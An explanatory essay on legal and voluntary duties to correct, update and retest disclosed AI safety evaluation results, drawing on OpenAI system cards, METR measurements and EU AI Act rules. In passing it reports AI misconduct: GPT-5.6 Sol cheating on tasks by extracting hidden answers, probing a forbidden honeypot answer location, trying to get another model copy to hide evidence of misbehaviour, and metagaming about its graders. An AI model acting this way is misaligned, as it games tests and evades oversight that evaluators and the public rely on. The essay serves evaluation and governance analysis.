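# Duties to update disclosed AI safety evaluation results, and how they could be enforced

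## What is a disclosed safety evaluation result, and how does it go out of date?

A safety evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests to judge the risk a model poses. When they release the model, they publish the results and describe its safeguards in a public document called a system card or model card. They also send some results to regulators. Weeks or months later, a result can turn out to be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Company law and product-safety law have long had rules on when someone must correct an earlier statement. The rules for AI safety results are new. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026.

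### What the tests measure

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released revised versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The accompanying system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), covers all three kinds of test. To test ability, OpenAI gave the models 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. A model earns credit on a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. To test tendency, OpenAI simulated long conversations on subjects such as self-harm and measured the share of replies that followed its policies. To test safeguards, it attacked the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse.

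A score means little until someone compares it with a threshold. Some thresholds appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses risks and chooses safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, covers the twelve frameworks METR could find in December 2025, nine of which contain ability thresholds. Most of these thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. For instance, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests this indirectly, using four proxies for laboratory skill, each with an indicative pass mark. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol cleared three of the four, so OpenAI treated the model as High and applied the safeguards for that level.

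A disclosed result includes both a score and the judgement the developer drew from it, and either can turn out to be wrong even if the other is right. For example, correcting a scoring error in one of those four biology tests might not change the "High" label.

It also matters whether the developer ran the test before or after adding safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, compared two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. Both answered 70–75% of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests the researchers put to it, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Either number alone would have given a poor picture of the risk. (The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so their knowledge test was a stand-in, and they called their own risk thresholds arbitrary.)

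### Who receives the result

The public gets the system card, while regulators get separate documents. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice, for example, give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on a model's systemic risks. Customers mostly rely on what is public, and they need to know which model it describes. The model's name may not be enough to tell them. In August, OpenAI put the revised GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version, under the same name, in its coding product Codex.

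Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but largely on the developer's terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its write-up. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and signed off on the final text in the system card.

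The arrangement went furthest in the autumn of 2026, when four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access still depends on company policy. An evaluator can therefore know that the public version of a result is incomplete but be unable to complete it.

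### Four different duties

People often speak of a duty to "update" a safety result when they mean one of four things.

A duty to correct requires a developer to fix a statement that was wrong when the developer made it. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed a hacking test, then discovers that a broken script had marked successes as failures. The report was false from the start, even though the model hasn't changed since.

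A duty to update covers a statement that was right when made but that later events have made wrong. A possible example comes from Anthropic, which, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). This estimate alone does not show that Anthropic crossed the threshold, because METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and very tentatively. Anthropic would have a duty to update its August statement if the threshold was crossed in the autumn, but a duty to correct it if the company's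 own data already showed a crossing in August.

A duty to supplement is an obligation to add information that an earlier disclosure lacked. In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and a second document that it received on 3 March, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the second document. Until Anthropic did so, METR had information that readers of the public version lacked.

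A duty to retest requires a developer to run its evaluations again. In August, OpenAI reran its biology tests on the revised GPT-5.6 models instead of carrying over the July results. Without a duty to retest, a developer could avoid the other duties by never testing again, because it would have nothing to correct, update or add.

### How results fail

A result goes out of date most obviously when the developer changes the model. OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on its simulated self-harm conversations than the ChatGPT model it replaced. When OpenAI compares a new model with an old one, it uses the latest version of the old one, so the old model's score can differ from the one published at launch. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with current ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

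A model's score can also rise without any change to the model, because someone has found a better way to bring out what it can do. Evaluators call this elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, training and computing time that go into a test. OpenAI describes its own ability results as a lower bound for this reason. For example, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports results on ARC-AGI-3, which is a set of puzzle environments and not a safety test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with a layer designed for OpenAI's model. The lower score is accurate as a record of one test but badly wrong as a claim about what the model can do. Which duty applies will therefore often depend on how the developer worded the original claim.

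Sometimes the test itself has a bug, a bad answer key or a mistake in its statistics. METR's time horizons, discussed below, are an example.

Incidents are harder to interpret. If a developer reports that a model never did something in a thousand trials, a single case among millions of uses does not refute the report, though it may well show that people were wrong to be reassured by it. Yet for some questions incidents are the best evidence. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted incidents from inside OpenAI, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also said that a conventional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring. Evidence from use can also be more reassuring than evaluation results. OpenAI saw no rise in bad self-harm responses when it tried the August model with real users,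 and said it would investigate the mismatch.

Finally, the tools and safeguards around a model can change even if the model stays the same. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers (programs that screen for harmful requests and answers) that protect the live product. If it weakened those classifiers, the jailbreak score would still be accurate, but the product would be less safe. Similarly, a model that could only write about an attack may be able to carry one out once it has a browser and a command line.

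Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. That seems right for evaluations too, because it settles in advance much of the argument about whether a change matters.

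### A worked example: METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human, not the AI. These figures inform risk judgements. For example, METR cited a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from its predecessor.

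METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then has the model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so *p* is one half.

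In March 2026 METR found that its code did not match this method. The program also penalised steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly (METR, 2026). Strong models succeed on many of the longest tasks in the set, so flatter curves reached the 50% mark at longer task lengths and overstated these models' horizons. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The news site Aigazine had reported METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR replaced the first estimate after eleven days, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

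If that figure had been a legal disclosure, the duty would have been to correct it, because the number was wrong when METR published it and the model had not changed. It is less clear whether the error was material, meaning important enough to change the judgement of the person the disclosure is for. The corrected value is well inside the original interval. The error would matter a great deal to a regulator with a threshold at 14 hours but hardly at all to one with a threshold at 40 hours.

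METR's post also shows how hard it is to separate an error from a choice of method. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the Opus 4.6 horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and fitting other reasonable curves cuts recent horizons by up to 35%. Both effects are bigger than the mistake. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the data with a more flexible model and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold jump. None of this makes METR's published number false, so a duty to correct would not apply to it. A duty to supplement might, if the developer had left out the uncertainty.

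GPT-5.6 Sol poses a different problem because it cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores the attempts that involved cheating.

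| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the highest figure as nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it had already warned that its tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours.

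Suppose a developer had filed only the 11.3-hour figure. The developer would not need to correct it, because it follows the standard method, or update it, because no later event has made it out of date. The duty would be to supplement it. I think the omission would be material, even if the developer argued that METR had concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A reader given only 11.3 hours would believe that the measurement had succeeded.

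 That reply is weak, because a reader given only 11.3 hours would believe that the measurement had succeeded.

Only a duty to retest could produce a better result, and better tests do become available. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. The law would have to specify whether anyone must retest old models when a better test becomes available.

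### The six parts of a duty

Any rule that requires developers to correct, update, supplement or retest has to specify six things.

- Trigger: the event or knowledge that starts the obligation. It might be a change to the model, a serious incident, a new test result or a date in the calendar. The EU's Code of Practice names several such events.
- Knowledge: what the developer must know, or ought to have known. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a research speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR's later figure was 1.9, because METR included data from unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders could not have known that. A rule that counts only actual knowledge also rewards a developer for not looking.
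- Materiality: how much a result must change before the duty applies, and in whose eyes. A crossed threshold is the easy case. GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a loss of confidence in the measurement should count too, even when nobody can say what the right number is.
- Deadline: how long the developer has. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon run, so a developer can report that a figure is faulty well before it can supply a new one. A sensible rule would set separate deadlines for the two.
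- Recipient: who must hear of the change. A regulator can take details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging in public, but a customer who relied on the old system card learns nothing from a confidential filing.
- Sanction: what happens to a developer that stays silent. METR fixed its own error, and published an explanation, with no penalty hanging over it. A developer with a product to sell has more to lose from a correction, and without a sanction it can weigh that loss against nothing but its reputation.

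## What do developers do now when a published result changes?

A developer that finds a fault in a published result can edit the document and date the change, publish an addendum, or change the number without telling readers. OpenAI has done all three since October 2025. Its documents are detailed enough for readers to track individual numbers across versions, though its practices may not be typical.

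### The GPT-6 Astra change log

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September 2026. By the end of the month its change log had six entries under three dates.

On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote parts of the section on alignment, which covers whether the model stays within the limits people set for it. It explained which tests it had built after training the model, and how one of them, the honeypot test, related to a July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. The honeypot test gives a model the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI also plants a second answer in the surrounding test software, where the model is not allowed to look. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that location in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. A score of zero is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on something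 similar, so the clarification matters even though the score stayed the same. OpenAI also expanded its warning that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

The second entry for that day concerns "metagaming", where a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it instead of doing the task. OpenAI said the change affected both naming and substance. It clarified that it detects metagaming only when the model writes the reasoning down, and it added examples. It also removed a plot comparing models, "to reduce confusion". The removal is harder to defend, because someone who opens the card today can't see the plot or judge whether it was confusing. OpenAI could have kept the plot and added a warning.

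On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, to correct a "misconfiguration". The change log notice doesn't include the old scores or describe the misconfiguration, so readers can't tell from it how large the change was or whether it favoured Astra. In the corrected card, Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave Astra 63.4 and Sol the same 60.5. If the card originally had 63.4 for Astra too, the correction was small and in Astra's favour, widening its lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

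OpenAI handled another change that day much better. It had updated some of its alignment tests, so it added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can see that OpenAI retested the model, and they can compare the two sets of results.

The other two entries are supplements. One is an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The other, dated 29 September, covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The product around Astra had changed, but the model had not.

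### Three GPT-5.6 cards in six weeks

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of partners early access to the GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) said the company planned to publish an updated version when the models became generally available, which it did 13 days later. The updated *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) kept the same risk levels and HealthBench scores, and added that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

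On 3 August, OpenAI then made a dated addition to the full card about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score of 1.000 in one of the original tests, which could mean either that the model was very robust or that the attacks were too weak. So OpenAI added results against GPT-Red, an attacker model that it had trained to find new attacks. A month later, in the Astra card, OpenAI dropped the older tests because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI added the GPT-Red results voluntarily. A duty to correct would not have required them, because the 1.000 was no longer informative but was not wrong.

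OpenAI published a separate card for the August update of GPT-5.6 because the July versions stayed in use. This keeps the old record intact, but two sets of results now exist under one name. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in the July card and 54.0 in the August one. These scores are for different models, so neither corrects the other. OpenAI also ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which may account for part of the gap. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards because of differences like these. The warning is fair, but it means readers can't use a later card to check an earlier one.

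OpenAI did make some comparisons possible. Its August card gave results for three successive versions of an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, side by side. The share of acceptable answers on gore rose from 0.604 in the original to 0.797 after an update in May and 0.827 after another in June. On hateful content it fell from 1.000 to 0.965 with the June update. After that update, the launch figures understated the model's performance on gore and slightly overstated it on hateful content.

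OpenAI reran most of its biology tests but skipped one, in which a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package genetic material. It is one of three tests for the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI goes by the majority. The model had already scored below the threshold on the other two, so the third could not have changed the outcome. That reasoning is sound for the label, but the latest result on that ability is still the July score of 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600.

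OpenAI's reason for skipping the tests of AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, is weaker. It argued that the August model performed much like the July model, which had been below the High threshold, on several general intelligence tests. Similar general scores make a jump in one specific ability unlikely, but they don't rule it out. For hacking, OpenAI tested near-final versions of the models and reported that it added no new training to advance cyber ability afterward. An update can therefore mix new measurements, old measurements and inferences, and a useful change log would label each result accordingly.

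### Late cards and missing versions

Developers sometimes change a model before they update its documentation. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) 24 days later, on 27 October. The company reported that the update cut responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%, so the old card probably made the product look worse than it was. If the update had made the model worse, the same delay would have falsely reassured users. For the GPT-5.6 update of August 2026, OpenAI released the card and the models on the same day.

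A developer may also release a model without its own system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. A duty that applies only to published results would not help there, because OpenAI had published no result for Pro to correct. A later section discusses allegations about missing disclosures made by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

By late 2026, addenda had become routine. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, another for Luna dated 29 October, and an addendum to the Astra card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Separate documents preserve the earlier text better than edits do, but a customer who finds only the original card may not realise that a later document has superseded it.

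Anthropic's risk reports, such as the one from August 2026, are another format. A new report can revise a judgement while the old one remains on record with its original date. But the next report may be months away, and the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 needed revision within weeks.

### Edits without a notice

A silent edit would change a published result without a date or explanation and remove the old figure from the page. The closest documented case involves the Astra launch announcement, not the system card. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September. OpenAI first published it shortly after 2 p.m., then withdrew it. The company would not disclose the reason but said it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. When the page came back, several numbers were different, and some then changed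 again.

| Result | First copy, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

The first three rows are at least close to being safety results, unlike the mathematics scores. OpenAI listed the hallucination benchmark under alignment. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first copy and nearly five times in the second.

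An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points" and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimates. A change from 4.2% to 2% is within a few percentage points, yet it halves the error rate. Whether chance could explain it depends on the size of the test, since two runs could easily differ by that much with 100 questions but rarely would with 1,000. Readers cannot check the explanation because the system card does not give the number of test items, an omission that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Forlini.

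The exploit test measures whether a model can turn software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks. OpenAI told Forlini that it was looking into changing the score back from 11.5% to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It did change the score back, but in a footnote to a later copy of the announcement, it called the 5.5% an artifact of a limit on the number of turns that real customers would not face, and gave 11.5% as the result with fewer limits. The first explanation makes 5.5% the fair figure for customers, while the second makes it 11.5%. The footnote is still an improvement, since it gives both numbers and a reason.

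None of this proves that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. Some of the edits helped a competitor, raising the HealthBench Professional scores of two Anthropic models by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, as developers settle the model version and test settings. But he wanted companies to report what had changed about a test whenever they revise a score. That would take little effort, because whoever replaces a number presumably knows why.

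Forlini also recalled a different kind of fault from 2025, when Meta was reported to have boosted its Llama 4 model's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Meta denied this, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. An edit history would not reveal such a fault, because the original score would already come from the wrong model.

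Outsiders can catch edits if they save a copy before the page changes. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors company documents, compared the 7 and 9 September versions of the page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card and found new links to related publications but no sentences added or removed. Such monitoring can't show why a page changed, and it misses any version that nobody saved.

OpenAI's practice varied a good deal even within the same summer:

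| Change | Dated notice | Old result still visible | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra card, HealthBench scores | Yes | No | "Misconfiguration", no details |
| Astra card, updated alignment tests | Yes | Yes | New versions of the tests |
| GPT-5.6 card, prompt injection | Yes | Yes | To complement the earlier tests |
| GPT-5.6 August update | Yes, as a new card | Yes | New versions of the models |
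| Astra launch announcement | No | Mostly in web archives | General statement to a journalist, plus one footnote |

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, includes a conditional promise to revise results. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting a model's risks, it "will update" the Model Report "as appropriate", after completing a new risk assessment. The framework's examples of such triggers are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a riskier use or integration, and a serious incident.

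A scoring error would not trigger this promise if the model's risks remained acceptable, however wrong the published score. The promise also covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI uses the same kind of report as its transparency report in California, but the promise does not extend to models that fall only under Californian law. (A later section covers what a published framework obliges a company to do under state law.) There is also no deadline for correcting a system card.

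OpenAI also "will" decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases. Astra overtook GPT-5.6 Sol eight weeks after Sol's full card appeared. If a review of Sol had been due in mid-August, OpenAI could have skipped the update because Astra was less than a month away, even though customers kept using Sol.

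OpenAI commits less firmly to retesting. Between full assessments, it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. This weakens its promise to update when it has reasonable grounds for doubt, because the tests most likely to produce those grounds are optional. For GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI went further and wrote that it "will run automated red teaming continuously during deployment", meaning simulated attacks, and that it retests after fixing reported jailbreaks. That commitment does not include publishing what the attacks find.

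Two other provisions would be useful models for a duty to update results. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. If it published those conditions with each result, outsiders could tell when one had occurred. It also promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material change to the framework, which is a firmer rule than it has for revising test results.

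Embedded outside evaluators, which developers pledged to accept in September 2026, could fill part of this gap. Someone working inside the company can learn that a rerun has gone badly before any outsider has reason to ask. But with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, the developer still decides whether to change its own document. A stronger pledge would let the evaluator attach a dated note to the published result, or require the developer to respond publicly to the evaluator's findings by a fixed date.

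## Does European Union law require updates?

European Union law does require updates, but mainly in documents that only regulators can read. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must keep their evaluation results up to date for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out when a developer should reassess a model and file a revised report. But a developer that finds a wrong number in its public system card may have no duty under these rules to correct the card.

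### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, meaning a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must write technical documentation that includes its testing process and results, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The developer must also keep information on the model's abilities and limits up to date for companies that build on it. Some open-source models are exempt from these documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

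The Act doesn't define "up to date". A provider that reruns a test or finds a scoring error should presumably add the new or corrected result to the file. The phrase less clearly requires providers to rerun tests, because a file of year-old results can still be a current record of every test the provider has done. The AI Office also can't tell that a file is out of date until it requests the file.

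Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Commission could argue that the state-of-the-art requirement calls for retesting, since last year's methods may no longer qualify. But Article 55 specifies no date or event after which a provider must test again.

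The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models on the market by then. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the Act a few days earlier, but according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the most significant change was a later start for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools.

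| Document | Where the duty comes from | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results | Article 53 | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information on the model's abilities and limits | Article 53 | Companies that build on the model |
| Summary of training content | Article 53 | The public |
| Serious incident reports | Article 55 and the Code | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
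| Model Report | The Code | AI Office |
| Summary of the Model Report | The Code | The public, in some cases |

The training summary is the only one of these that every provider must publish, and it contains no safety results.

### When a signatory must reassess a model

The Code of Practice turns these general duties into procedures. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments for models with systemic risk. The most important document for evaluation results is the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

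- One of the conditions that the signatory listed in advance, as a reason to revisit its explanation, has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) have changed materially or will do so. This could follow from more training, new tools or more computing time per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into materially different products.
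- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Something has materially weakened the external validity of the evaluations, meaning how well they predict what happens outside the test. The same point covers material improvements in evaluation methods, and any other reason to think the risk assessment materially inaccurate.

The last example matters most for old results because it can apply even if the model hasn't changed. When METR published measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, a signatory whose explanation relied on the older time horizons had reason to check whether that explanation still held. A signatory that discovers a broken script in one of its own tests also has reason to check.

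However, as with the promise in OpenAI's framework, a wrong number matters only if it affects the conclusion about risk. METR's coding error made recent models look more capable than they were, so the corrected figures would have strengthened a claim that the models were safe. A signatory that had used the faulty figures would have had no reason under this rule to update its report, though an error of the same size that made the models look less capable could have required an update.

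It is less clear how significant a listed event must be to justify an update. Read literally, the list makes any near miss involving "a similar model" a ground for an update, even when the model belongs to a competitor, so every large developer would have to rewrite its reports after each publicised incident. The more natural reading is that an incident elsewhere counts only if it weakens the signatory's own explanation, though a company can easily persuade itself that the incident does not.

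Once the rule applies, the signatory has to carry out a full risk assessment, not just update its paperwork. It must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It can reuse any parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The Code therefore contains a duty to retest, but the signatory initially decides which old results are still valid.

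Between full assessments, signatories "will" run lighter evaluations at set points, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of training computation. Each company chooses these points and must justify them in its safety framework. OpenAI's promise that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations looks weaker.

### How quickly the AI Office hears

If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the changed version. OpenAI's practice in October 2025, when it changed ChatGPT's default model and documented the change 24 days later, would be the wrong way round if the change had materially affected a systemic risk. (The public addendum doesn't show what OpenAI told the AI Office, or when.)

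For other causes, the signatory should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. Once the update has received the company's internal approvals, the company has five business days to give the AI Office access. If a company argues for two months about whether a result still holds and then approves an update on a Monday, it meets the five-day deadline as long as the AI Office has the update by the following Monday. The only dispute would be whether two months was reasonable.

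The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance either. It receives the first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report, or an update, up to 15 business days late, but it has to supply an interim version with its core reasoning in the meantime. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete evaluation results.

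The Code's rules on serious incidents are much stricter:

| Event | Deadline for telling the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |
| Material doubt about the reasons for accepting a model's risks | A reasonable time, then 5 business days after internal approval |

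The first four deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must say so if it still lacks required information, update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The same structure would suit evaluation results. A developer could tell the AI Office within days that a figure was unreliable, and supply a better one after rerunning the test.

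### The six-monthly update

A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for models that are among its most capable on the market. If OpenAI filed its report on GPT-5.6 Sol when the full system card came out on 9 July 2026, the next would be due by 9 January 2027. Astra would have overtaken Sol four months before that deadline, and the Code doesn't specify how many of a company's models count as its most capable, so Sol might no longer need the update.

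The Code doesn't require a periodic update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI's framework has the same three exceptions, but its first is looser because it applies when a model's capabilities have not *materially* changed. The Code's version applies only if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed.

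Industry objects that six-monthly reporting is not based on risk. A model that has been on the market for a year without trouble may be less dangerous than one about to launch, yet the same specialists would have to reassess the old one because six months had passed. The objection has some legal support, since under the Code the work should be proportionate to the risk.

A rule based only on risk, however, depends on someone noticing that the risk has changed, while a fixed date forces the company to check. The burden is also smaller than the objection implies, because the company can reuse any parts of its assessment that are still appropriate, and few companies are involved. The chairs who led the drafting said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

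This reply seems right, but it is also an argument against the exceptions. A company that relies on the first exception has to know that its model's abilities haven't changed, which is hard without testing. The exception for a forthcoming model has even less to do with risk.

### What the public learns

Each updated Model Report must include a changelog with a version number, the date and an explanation of how and why the report changed. Signatories must also keep detailed records of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after releasing a model. If a company replaced a figure on its website without explanation, the AI Office could ask for the original.

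The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. Summaries must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but companies can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards. Samwald and colleagues set no deadline for these summaries and don't require them to include a changelog.

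Confidentiality makes sense for details that would help attackers, but rarely for a corrected score. OpenAI could have published Astra's old HealthBench figures alongside the new ones without helping anyone do harm, but the Code would not have required it to.

### Signatories and everyone else

The Code is voluntary. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that have signed it. Signing gives a provider an accepted way to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

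The Commission fines providers for breaching the Act, so breaking a promise in the Code is not automatically an offence. If a signatory never updated its Model Report after a serious incident, the Commission would have to argue that it had failed to assess its risks under Article 55, or had let its documentation go out of date under Article 53. The Code would support that argument by showing what the company had agreed was appropriate. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

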